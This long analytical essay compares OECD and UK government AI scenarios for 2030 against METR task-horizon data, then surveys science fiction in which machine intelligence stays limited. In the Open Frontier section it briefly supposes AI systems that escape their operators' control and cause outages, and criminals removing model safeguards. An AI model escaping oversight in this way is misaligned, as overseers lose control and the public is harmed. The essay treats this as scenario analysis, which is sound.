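Governments have to plan for 2030 without knowing whether any of these limits will stop AI from improving. Two official sets of scenarios are meant to help them. Hobbs and colleagues wrote one for the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, which published it in February 2026. The UK Government Office for Science published the other, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Both include futures in which AI improves slowly, and the OECD set has one in which it hardly improves at all. Each also includes a future in which AI improves quickly and helps speed up its own development, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

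### How to build a scenario

Forecasters try to say what will probably happen, whereas scenario writers pick a few important uncertainties, decide how each turns out, and describe a future in which those outcomes fit together.

In 2023 the British team built its scenarios from five uncertainties, chosen with help from over 70 experts, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030. This produced 32 possible futures. The team removed the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has new text and treats job losses separately from the use of AI. It scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

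AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, but the experts voted for variety, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how likely a slowdown is.

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists and extended trends in AI performance to mid-2030. Their four main scenarios differ only in the pace of progress.

Neither body gives probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues found that the specialists had little confidence in their own predictions, and that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the scenarios. The Government Office for Science argues that more data or calculation can't settle this kind of uncertainty. Assigning probabilities is also difficult because the scenarios overlap and leave gaps. For example, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stall, so probabilities for the four OECD scenarios would not have to add up to 100 per cent.

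This caution makes the scenarios less useful to an official who can prepare for only one future and needs some idea of which is most likely. Rough probabilities are possible, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill showed for the feedback loops in AI development. The OECD's specialists did have expectations for 2030, and these matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues.

### The OECD's four paths

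The OECD rates AI on nine human abilities, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. AI systems from late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues | 2030 if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
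| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best of 2025, though companies keep finding new uses for it. It quickly does some tasks that would take a person hours, but people have to write detailed prompts, provide context and check the results. It still makes things up, loses track of what it is doing on long tasks and can't take part smoothly in group conversations.

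In the Progress Slows scenario, AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle well-defined tasks that take hours or days, often about as reliably as a person. People still define the tasks and review important decisions. Robots mostly stay in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses.

For each case, Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete at least half the time. The days and months in this table count all 24 hours of each day, so two days means 48 hours of skilled work, or six eight-hour working days.

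| Type of task | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows |
|---|---|---|
| Answering PhD-level science questions | 1 day | Over 1 month |
| Solving hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Writing software | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without human intervention | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Finding its way around websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
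| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

Technical limits, falling investment, public caution or government policy could cause AI progress to stall or slow. The historical comparison for a stall is the passenger plane, which stopped getting faster around 1960, at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Airlines still went on to carry many times more passengers. The comparison for a slowdown is antibiotic discovery, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as researchers used up the easy discoveries.

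A stall seemed more plausible when Hobbs and colleagues collected their evidence. On a public website where people compare AI answers, users did not prefer GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to updated versions of the older GPT-4o. But GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent on a school mathematics competition on which GPT-4o had scored 42 per cent. Some of the specialists suggested that most users wouldn't notice the improvement because they never ask for difficult mathematics or code.

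The OECD also describes variants, in which one or two abilities depart from the main scenario by a single point:

| Variant | What changes | Result in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool (stall) | Better problem solving | AI gets better at code, theorems or medical diagnosis, but can't link tasks together to reach a larger goal |
| Simple agents (stall) | Better judgement of its own reasoning | AI does simple computer jobs by itself, but has few new ideas |
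| Simple robots (slowdown) | Better handling of objects and robotic intelligence | Robots cope with clutter, bad weather and changing light |
| Socially limited AI (slowdown) | Worse social interaction | AI can analyse a written argument between colleagues but can't take part in their meeting |

### The curves behind the scenarios

To set the task lengths for a stall, Hobbs and colleagues double the length that AI could manage in 2025 and stop there. For a slowdown, they make each doubling take 30 per cent longer than the last. In software, the first doubling takes seven months, the second about nine and the third about twelve. Task length on this path never reaches a plateau, and eventually grows in proportion to roughly the 2.6th power of time.

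In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 70 months, so the curve has a finite-time singularity around mid-2031. The singularity doesn't appear in the paper because Hobbs and colleagues stop at one-month tasks, beyond which they think the measure breaks down.

They call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary, but the scenario's timing depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 30 per cent less time than the last, AI would reach the abilities in this scenario in 2027. At 3 per cent it would reach them in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

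### Two slowdowns in Britain

None of the British scenarios has AI progress stalling. Even the lowest capability score, 1, represents AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. In the 2023 set, the scenario closest to a stall was called "AI Disappoints", which the Government Office for Science has replaced with "Slow Burn" because it no longer expects AI to disappoint conclusively.

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both score 1 on capability and describe nearly identical AI abilities. By 2030, AI writes almost all code, beats experts on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and works like a competent assistant on well-defined tasks. It remains poor at open-ended work and at keeping skills it learns on the job. Progress slows after 2028 in both scenarios, though in Open Frontier the reason is a geopolitical conflict that interrupts the supply of chips.

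In the Slow Burn scenario, employers give AI little freedom to act because they worry about legal liability and mistakes, and because much of the public opposes it. Firms adopt AI about as fast as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. Job losses mostly affect junior staff who do routine work.

In the Open Frontier scenario, AI spreads more like the internet did. Many companies and countries offer cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and these are almost as good as the best private ones. Businesses adapt the models to their own work and let them do more without supervision. Technology, finance and professional firms lay off many junior employees and some middle managers.

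Open models also make AI more dangerous in this scenario, because criminals can remove the safeguards. Attackers run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks, defenders fall behind, and AI systems that have escaped their operators' control cause service outages. In Slow Burn, defenders find and fix security flaws about as fast as attackers can use them.

AI is affordable in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, so open models may not be the cause of Open Frontier's job losses. The bigger difference is how much employers let AI do unsupervised. Five of the six scores differ between the two scenarios, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one assumption. The Government Office for Science expects people to give insecure AI less autonomy, yet AI in Open Frontier is less secure than in Slow Burn and gets more autonomy. Competition might push firms to take the risk. Alternatively,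 frequent attacks might deter them, leaving Britain with as much crime as in Open Frontier but a job market like Slow Burn's.

### The two sets side by side

The OECD and British scores in this table use different scales. An OECD score of 5 means roughly human level, while British scores of 1 and 5 mark the lowest and highest outcomes that seemed plausible for 2030.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Economic growth |
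|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: Progress Stalls | 2 to 3, as in 2024 | Existing uses keep spreading | No estimate | No estimate |
| OECD: Progress Slows | 2 to 4 | Could be fast or slow | No estimate | No estimate |
| OECD: Progress Continues | 3 to 4 | Could be fast or slow | No estimate | No estimate |
| OECD: Progress Accelerates | 4 to 5 | Could be fast or slow | No estimate | No estimate |
| UK: Slow Burn | 1 | 1, like electricity | 1 | Slightly higher |
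| UK: Open Frontier | 1 | 3, like the internet | 3 | Moderately higher |
| UK: Augmented Growth | 3 | 4, like smartphones | 2 | A boom, at the rates of the early 2000s |
| UK: Transformation Economy | 3 | 5, faster than any earlier technology | 4 | Lower, as jobs disappear and profits go abroad |
| UK: Take-Off | 5 | 4, also unusually fast | 5 | As fast as in the post-war boom |

The British scenario Slow Burn roughly matches the OECD's Progress Slows, and the two British scenarios with a capability score of 3 are close to the OECD's Progress Continues, in which AI does month-long jobs on a computer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both teams used METR's data, and the British team thanks Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the outside experts who gave advice or review.

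AI has the same abilities in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but it helps workers in the first and replaces them in the second. In Transformation Economy, unemployed people spend less, which cancels almost all of the expected gain in growth.

None of the nine scenarios contains transformative automation by 2030. The Government Office for Science suggests that the economy in Augmented Growth could expand by as much as a third during the 2030s, or 2.9 per cent a year. Even in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task and rapidly improves itself, growth reaches only the level of the post-war boom, about 3 per cent a year in Britain. That AI has existed for only about a year by 2030, and the Office thinks growth could become unprecedented later. In this scenario, the Office's fastest, the intelligence explosion still comes before the economic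 transformation.

### Which stall has already failed

On METR's tests, AI exceeded the software ceiling in the OECD's stall scenario around the time the OECD published it. The ceiling was a time horizon of four hours at 50 per cent success. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, though that measurement was very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the OECD paper, reached 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's range for it ran from 5 to 66 hours, and even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling.

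The other OECD paths were also too low. They start from METR's estimate for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. (The OECD paper also gives this as 217 minutes, probably by misreading the hours.) The table extends each path for 15 months from GPT-5's release in August 2025. The last column adjusts for a new set of test tasks, which led METR (2026) to raise its GPT-5 estimate by 55 per cent.

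| OECD path | Software horizon in November 2026, at 50% success | The same, from METR's revised starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| Progress Slows | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| Progress Continues | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 11 hours | 17 hours |

METR's actual figure for November was up to 27 hours. It comes from newer and harder tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but AI seems to have advanced faster than even the fastest path. At the current pace, it would pass the two-day horizon in the first half of 2027, whereas Progress Slows gives that horizon for 2030.

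The picture at 80 per cent success is less clear. The four-hour ceiling is for 50 per cent success, so it can't be compared with horizons at the higher rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 26 minutes at 80 per cent, and doubling that gives a ceiling of 52 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 managed only 27 minutes, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives revised figures of about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 for Opus 4.6, with a range for Opus 4.6 of 27 to 170. The models of early 2026 had therefore probably just passed the ceiling at 80 per cent success, but the data can't confirm it.

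Hobbs and colleagues expect horizons at 80 per cent success to be five to ten times shorter than those at 50 per cent. A 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would therefore correspond to roughly three to five hours at 80 per cent, well above 52 minutes. This is an estimate, and it still describes tidy test tasks.

Real work is messier than tests, and Naam finds that between June and October the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could do at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than test trends had implied, though the length of tasks they could do at 50 per cent success was rising fast.

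AI could therefore still stall in two ways. It could stop improving now, at a much higher level than the OECD assumed, or it could keep getting better at tests while people still had to prompt it carefully and check its work, as in Progress Stalls. The narrow-tool variant resembles the second case, and 2026 partly fits it because AI's most spectacular results were in mathematics. But AI also improved greatly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so its gains were not all narrow.

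### Slow Burn after six months

The British scenarios are harder to refute, because the slowdown in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier begins only after 2028. But the AI they describe for 2030 resembles AI that already exists. In software and similar fields, it completes tasks that would take an experienced person days, and the 27 hours already reached is more than three working days. It also can't produce scientific breakthroughs by itself and struggles to have original ideas. Those limits are hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported.

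If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until November 2028, it would reach about 2,700 hours, well over a working year. AI that stopped improving then would still be far more capable than the AI in Slow Burn, at least on tests. AI would end up as limited as it is in Slow Burn only if the slowdown started much sooner than it does in the scenario, or if progress on tests translated into little progress on ordinary work.

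Slow Burn matches the evidence on adoption better. The Government Office for Science reports that about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. These figures, together with the surveys in which most executives saw no effect on jobs, are close to the wide but shallow use that the scenario describes.

In late 2026, AI was at least as capable as in Slow Burn, but adoption was still near the bottom of the scale. No British scenario combines highly capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science admits this could happen, but generally assumes better AI leads to more use. The missing combination is the most serious gap in the set, because law, habit and distrust could hold automation back for years while AI kept improving.

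### What the scenarios can't show

Scenarios are most useful for finding out where a plan would fail. A ministry that intends to replace its clerks with AI could ask what would happen in Slow Burn, where AI still needs regular human help, if the clerks had already gone. But officials can also choose the scenarios that suit them. In the Government Office for Science's worked example, the British health department assumed advanced AI and tested its plans only against the three faster scenarios, so it would not have discovered how a slowdown might affect them.

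The British scenarios also leave out any new government action, so that officials can test policies against them. That suits their purpose, but it excludes policies that might slow automation, such as a law that kept people in certain jobs. The OECD includes government policy among the possible causes of a stall or slowdown, but doesn't work out how such a policy would affect employment or growth.

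The largest gap in these scenarios is the period after 2030, which they cover briefly or not at all. Hobbs and colleagues stop in 2030, but note that some specialists who expect slow progress until then still expect AI to match people in later decades. The British team adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario. After Slow Burn, firms might learn to use AI well and growth might pick up, or AI might have no more effect than office computers did in the 1990s. Researchers might also find a new design that restarts rapid progress, perhaps when institutions have stopped expecting it. Most passenger planes have flown at about the same speed for more than sixty years. If AI progress stalls by 2030, nobody will be able to tell at that point whether it has reached a similar plateau or will resume in two or three years.

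## Fiction and scenarios in which machine intelligence stays limited

The official scenarios barely cover the decades after 2030, but science-fiction writers have described machines that stay limited for centuries. Vernor Vinge, one of the most careful of these writers, repeatedly explored what would happen if the singularity he had predicted, the arrival of minds that surpass humans intellectually in every way, never came.

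Vinge gave his fullest answer in a San Francisco lecture, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). He still thought that, short of a catastrophe, a singularity was the most likely outcome, and that it would make planning for the far future impossible. The lecture was about the case in which no singularity comes and plans that reach beyond the next fifty years might matter a great deal.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

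Vinge's explanation starts with a failure to write software that makes full use of faster computers. Larger and larger projects fail until their owners abandon them, however much they have spent. This had already happened at the FBI and the American tax service and in air traffic control, according to a summary of the lecture, the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). Attempts at total automation fail worst. Human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but Vinge pointed out that a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same place at once.

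Customers then stop paying for faster chips because they can't do anything useful with the extra speed. Manufacturers take longer to develop each new generation, and Moore's Law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, ends even though physics would allow more. Next, progress slows in materials science, which relies on new computers and would have made better chips possible. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that can make proper use of the databases. Nobody ever develops strong AI or machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule. Vinge called the early years of this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

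Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that a software system can achieve rises with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software therefore improves by only the same amount every two years.

That sounds like a recipe for a plateau, but the law isn't enough to cause one. Let H be the power of the hardware, and suppose that engineers use software to design better hardware, so that the percentage growth of H is proportional to what the software can do. Then

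dH/dt = kH log H

This curve grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity at a definite date. Hardware growth would be explosive even under Murphy's law, unless the engineering also got harder quickly enough to cancel the effect. Vinge's chain therefore depends on its later steps, in which either demand for chips must fall or software must be too poor to help with radical hardware research at all. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* lists the second of these as a symptom.

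### The symptoms in 2026

Vinge listed symptoms so that people could watch for them. Most had not appeared by late 2026.

| Symptom of an Age of Failed Dreams | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing software remains a job for human engineers | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, though people mostly decide what to build |
| Projects that try to use more powerful hardware fail ever more badly | The biggest such projects, training runs for AI models, keep producing better models |
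| Attempts at total automation fail spectacularly | Mixed: driverless cars are spreading slowly, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of tasks that take a person two to eight hours |
| Demand for better hardware falls | AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022 |
| Research that depends on new computers stagnates | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, as Understanding AI reported, but laboratory work is harder to speed up |
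| No software can exploit the largest databases | Developers train AI models on them |

The first step in the chain failed, likely because of software complexity. In his 1993 essay, which an anthology reprinted with his later notes as *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge called this the strongest argument against a singularity. One of the two trends he suggested watching was progress with large software projects, and engineers have not become much better at these. In 2016, for example, Canada's government launched a payroll system that paid tens of thousands of its employees incorrectly, and it later decided to replace the system.

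The other trend was the use of biological models on large networks of processors, which might let people teach machines instead of programming them line by line. That describes neural networks fairly well. Developers train a language model on examples rather than writing out the rules it follows, and the result often works even though nobody fully understands it. Vinge's failure scenario assumed that people would never master this method.

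Moore's Law has also weakened in the opposite way from the one he described. Shrinking transistors further has become slow and very expensive, while demand for chips is higher than ever.

The chain could still start at a point like Vinge's second link if investors lost patience with AI companies' losses and chip orders collapsed, even though the software worked. The cause would then be financial, and companies would still have the models they had already trained.

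Vinge's list also includes a sign of fast progress rather than a stall. "Edelson's Law", which he credited to Steve Edelson, holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially. Vinge blamed this on technology advancing faster than human minds could follow, and hoped that people might catch up if it slowed. Scientists' growing backlog of untested ideas could be a mild case of this.

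It is too early to rule the scenario out. Vinge set his joke about it in 2040, with nerds wandering around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, barring something like a nuclear war. But a stall that began now would come after the software breakthrough that the scenario assumes never happens, so it would need another explanation, such as a shortage of chips, data or money.

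### Three paths after the failure

Vinge then asked where humanity might go over the next 50,000 years. He plotted the strongest single source of power people control against the size of the population. The curve begins with about 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than 100,000 people, and by 2007 it had reached 13-gigawatt power plants, some forty million times as powerful. His three continuations of the curve all assume that nobody invents faster-than-light travel.

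Vinge named the first scenario "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter one another by threatening total retaliation. Environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and on one "bad afternoon" they launch their missiles. In the Long Now Foundation's account, the survivors return to Stone Age conditions and gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter, but he thought people had forgotten how narrowly they escaped between 1970 and 1990, when a war could have used tens of thousands of warheads within days.

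In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully and settles at around three billion, with a high standard of living for everyone. These changes come mainly from education, communication and hope. Vinge also wanted research into extending human life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to look after the distant future. He compared this scenario to the comfortable end to progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in a 1969 book.

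The third path is "The Wheel of Time", in which disasters and recoveries repeat endlessly. Archaeologists become some of the most important people, along with the "software dumpster divers" who search old systems for lost tools and techniques.

The Long Now Foundation reports that Vinge considered this last path the most probable of the three. In his own notes, he says only that it is much more plausible than the Golden Age. He gave no numbers, and admitted that we know almost nothing about how deep such cycles would be or how long they would last. He thought humanity's best hope was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, because it has only one history to learn from. The settlements could make their own mistakes and exchange the results by radio.

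Vinge's three paths differ in whether people fight, how they treat the environment and how well they recover from accidents. AI plays little part in them, and its limits don't directly cause any of the outcomes. Vinge argued that a world without a singularity would face its old dangers for much longer. A plateau in AI capability would remove both the risks of superhuman machines and any help they might have given.

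### Six stories and their obstacles

Novelists have to decide what limits machine intelligence, or at least what keeps people in the story. In Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), attempts to create intelligent software have failed, and in his *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physical law limits intelligence. Frank Herbert used a ban on thinking machines in *Dune* (1965), and Neal Stephenson imagined advanced manufacturing without machine minds in *The Diamond Age* (1995). In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) and Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), machines put people out of work without being superhuman.

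| Story | What limits the machines | What they do | Who does the rest | Resulting society | Real hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | Software stops improving | Slow starflight, sensors, medicine | Programmers who dig through old code, and enslaved specialists | Trading fleets, and planets whose civilisations rise and fall | A capability plateau |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | The laws of physics vary across the galaxy | Up to human-level thought in some regions, far less in others | Humans and aliens | Countless civilisations, with godlike minds beyond them | None that matches closely |
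| *Dune* | A religious ban on thinking machines | Mechanical work that needs no judgement | People with highly trained or altered minds | A feudal empire | A lasting legal cap on AI |
| *The Diamond Age* | Machines never understand what they do | Making almost any object | Engineers, actors and craftsmen | Free necessities, with strong class divisions | Production transformed without an intelligence explosion |
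| *Player Piano* | Each machine stays within its speciality | Factory work, clerical work and economic planning | A small elite of engineers and managers | Comfort without useful work for most people | Transformative automation by specialised systems |
| *Manna* | At first, software can't see or handle things | Management, then nearly all work | Staff who take orders through headsets, then hardly anyone | Welfare dormitories in one country, shared plenty in another | Mental work automated before physical work |

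### Failed software and physical law

The human characters in *A Deepness in the Sky* live thousands of years after progress stopped. They travel between stars slower than light and run their ships on layers of software built up over millennia. A "programmer-archaeologist" solves a problem by finding the old program that already solved it. *A Finite Future* (Walton, 2011) describes these people as having some near-magical devices but no AI, no automatic translation and no way to copy a mind into a computer. They call the technologies they lack the Failed Dreams, and most of them no longer mind being without them.

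In Vinge's story, a rival group called the Emergents cruelly uses a disease to lock people's minds onto a single subject, a condition called Focus. These obsessive experts then run the group's ships, doing work that other authors would give to AI. This makes economic sense, because if a few mental tasks limit everything else and no machine can do them, whoever controls people who can do them gains an enormous advantage.

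The obstacle matches a real hypothesis, but part of it is already out of date. Ordinary software can now translate between human languages, which was one of the Failed Dreams. AI has also begun to do the programmer-archaeologist's job, as in Anthropic's software migrations.

*A Fire Upon the Deep*, which Vinge wrote first but set much later, gives a different reason for the same failure. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the novel's galaxy as divided into four concentric Zones of Thought. Human-level thought is impossible near the centre. Earth lies in the next region, the Slow Zone, where true AI and faster-than-light travel can't work. Both are possible farther out, in the Beyond, and superhuman minds live in the Transcend at the edge.

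A reader of both books therefore knows that the engineers in *A Deepness in the Sky* failed because of where they live. The engineers can't discover this, and after several thousand years of failure they conclude that the task is impossible, although they would succeed if they travelled far enough. Real engineers whose progress had levelled off would have a similar problem, because a long run of failures doesn't show whether the obstacle is physics or a missing idea.

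Vinge said in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009) that the Zones, which make intelligence depend on position in the galaxy, are "just a fiction to make these stories possible". No scientist proposes such a dependence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is clearly possible in a small object on Earth. The nearest serious idea is that brains do something today's computers can't match. Vinge's 1993 essay mentions the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued this, and a minority view that single neurons are far more powerful than they look.

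If that minority had been right, a brain might have been ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992, compared with a thousand times in the most optimistic estimate. If hardware power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would close in 20 years and the larger one in about 66, around 2058. Even the larger gap would only delay human-level hardware, unless chips stopped improving first. The estimate also matters less than it did, because AI now does work that few people expected it to do before such hardware existed.

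### Prohibition

In *Dune*, people revolted against thinking machines long ago, and a commandment has forbidden such machines ever since. TechnoLlama (2026), a technology-law blog, points out that humans had to develop extraordinary mental powers to replace them. Mentats work as living computers, the Bene Gesserit sisterhood trains its members in perception and control, and Guild Navigators guide ships between the stars. Some people who dislike AI now cite the revolt with approval, but TechnoLlama notes that it led to a brutal feudal society that treats many of these gifted people as property.

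Only Herbert's Guild can move goods and armies between planets, so even the emperor has to keep it content. In the weak-link model, a growing share of income goes to whoever does the last task that machines can't do, and the Guild collects that income for as long as the ban lasts.

Vinge thought no such ban could hold. In the 1993 essay he argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Herbert avoids this objection by making the ban part of a nearly universal religion, after a war that most people's ancestors fought. Even so, the glossary of *Dune* mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the war and still excel at making machines.

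AI could stop improving because of a ban, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* is a reasonable guide to one drawback, which is that people have to do the forbidden machines' work. The novel is a poor guide to how long a ban would last, because Herbert could simply decree that his held for more than ten thousand years. Real proposals to ban superintelligence have much weaker support than the commandment in *Dune*, and a real ban would get harder to enforce over time.

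Isaac Asimov did something similar in his *Foundation* novels, where the galactic empire has almost no robots. TechnoLlama attributes this to ancient prohibitions, though one robot survives and secretly steers history.

### Plenty without machine minds

Households in *The Diamond Age* own matter compilers, machines that build objects molecule by molecule from material piped in like water. Anyone can get free food and blankets from a public one. But the compilers need designs, which human engineers draw up. The characters no longer say "artificial intelligence" and prefer the humbler term "pseudo-intelligence".

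Stephenson imagines molecular assembly without AI, which reverses an assumption of Vinge's lecture, where assembly fails because it would need something like AI. Neither author gives much evidence about whether molecular assembly depends on AI, but the answer affects whether transformative automation requires a singularity. If Stephenson is right, machines that nobody would call intelligent could transform production, whereas if Vinge is right, that transformation has to wait for better AI.

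The novel also depicts a limit on automation that comes from taste and that more intelligence would not remove. Once compilers can make anything cheaply, rich customers want things made by hand, and a community of craftsmen lives by selling to them.

The plot follows Nell, a poor girl who acquires an interactive book called the Illustrated Primer, which answers her questions, invents stories for her and teaches her to reason. TechnoLlama counts it among the more accurate pictures of AI in fiction. The Primer can't produce a convincing human voice, so an actress called Miranda reads its words to Nell for years and comes to love her. Later an engineer makes copies with synthetic voices for a vast number of abandoned girls, who learn a great deal from them but don't have a person who reads to them and loves them.

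AI models in 2026 can already do most of what the Primer does, including the voice, so this part of the book has failed as a forecast of what machines would be unable to do. The underlying worry has held up better, since a child may need a person who cares about her even when a machine can read aloud just as well.

### Ordinary machines that replace people

*Player Piano* and *Manna* come closest to depicting transformative automation without a singularity. In Vonnegut's novel, engineers automated America's factories during a war, while the workers were away fighting. They recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs a row of lathes without him. Vonnegut had worked in public relations at General Electric, where he saw a computer-controlled machine cut parts for jet engines. Companies that now pay people to wear cameras and motion sensors, so that robots can learn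 from them, are using a more elaborate version of this method.

A huge computer, EPICAC, plans how much of everything the country should make. People with high enough test scores become engineers and managers. Most others have to choose between the army and a corps that repairs roads. They live comfortably but know that nobody needs them. One engineer loses his job after inventing a device that does it.

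Paul Proteus, the hero of Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, says the first industrial revolution made muscle power cheap and the second did the same to routine mental work. He wonders whether a third will replace real thinking, which the computer EPICAC can do only in specialized fields. Vonnegut therefore has the economic change happen separately from superhuman intelligence, and before it. But he was much too optimistic about simple machines. A machine run from tape can't adjust to a part that arrives at the wrong angle, and most adults still had jobs after seventy years of better automation.

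*Manna* begins with a program that manages the staff of a fast-food restaurant. It uses data from the cash registers to predict when the bins will fill up, and gives each employee instructions through a headset, one small step at a time. A fairly simple program can do this because the job divides into steps that can be timed, and because people still do the seeing and the physical work.

This order of events fits the evidence of 2026 better than Vonnegut's, since AI has advanced faster at work done on computers than at physical work. Brain also saw that workers who do the last human tasks should become expensive only if few people can do them, which the simplest version of the weak-link model can miss. Anyone can follow Manna's instructions, so workers are easy to replace and wages stay low.

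In Brain's story, robots that can see eventually take the physical jobs too. In the United States their owners keep the proceeds, and the unemployed live in cheap dormitories on welfare. In Australia a community gives every member an equal share of what the robots produce, and people spend their time as they like. The machines are much the same in both places. Two of the British government's scenarios for 2030 similarly have equal AI abilities but very different effects on jobs. Brain's contrast is too neat to be a forecast, and by the Australian half of the story the robots are so capable that their intelligence is barely limited.

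### Why writers want limited machines

Vinge limited AI in his fiction mainly for the sake of the storytelling, rather than because he thought such limits likely. In a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in part in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he complained that the prospect of superhuman minds made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He argued that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

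He tried several ways around the problem. The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) spend the singularity inside fields that stop time, and emerge to find everyone else gone. According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), he then invented the Zones of Thought because his best guesses led to a future that could not be described. The Zones first appeared in the short story "The Blabber".

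Vinge gave the clearest explanation of the Zones in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview with Blaschke. He loved stories about interstellar empires but believed that only posthuman beings would ever build one, which was sad because neither he nor his readers were posthuman. The Zones gave him a "very tunable restriction on progress". He added that readers can often spot the device an author uses to keep the world understandable. Either superhuman minds haven't arrived yet, or something keeps them out of the story so that it can be about "human-size characters". In a note to his 1993 essay, he called these devices a "bag of tricks".

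Even writers who have never worried about a singularity have the same difficulty. The blog TechnoLlama compares AI in fiction to magic in fantasy, which needs limits for the sake of the plot. *Star Trek* and *Project Hail Mary* both have AI that is less useful than a good model of 2026. If the computer in *Star Trek* could work out every possible course of a battle, the captain would have nothing to decide. The blog suggests that the ship's computers in *Project Hail Mary* are dim because cleverer ones would make the human hero and his alien friend less impressive.

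### The reaction of the 2000s

By the 2000s some writers were tired of the subject. *Superhuman Imagination*, Reason's interview with Vinge, reports in its introduction that many of the genre's leading authors were unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead. In a 2008 protest in Reactor, the novelist Jo Walton wrote that the singularity was a lovely idea for a story or two but a silly thing to believe. She complained that authors now felt obliged either to write about beings beyond human understanding or to explain why no such beings existed. She wanted spaceships, aliens and comprehensible technology back.

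Walton also argued that new inventions improve for a while and then level off. Someone who extended the trend in travel speeds from 1950, she wrote, would have expected faster-than-light travel by 1983, but jets hardly got any faster. That is a fair warning against assuming that trends will continue. However, she also thought computers had improved only incrementally since 1987, apart from the arrival of the internet, and that view now looks wrong.

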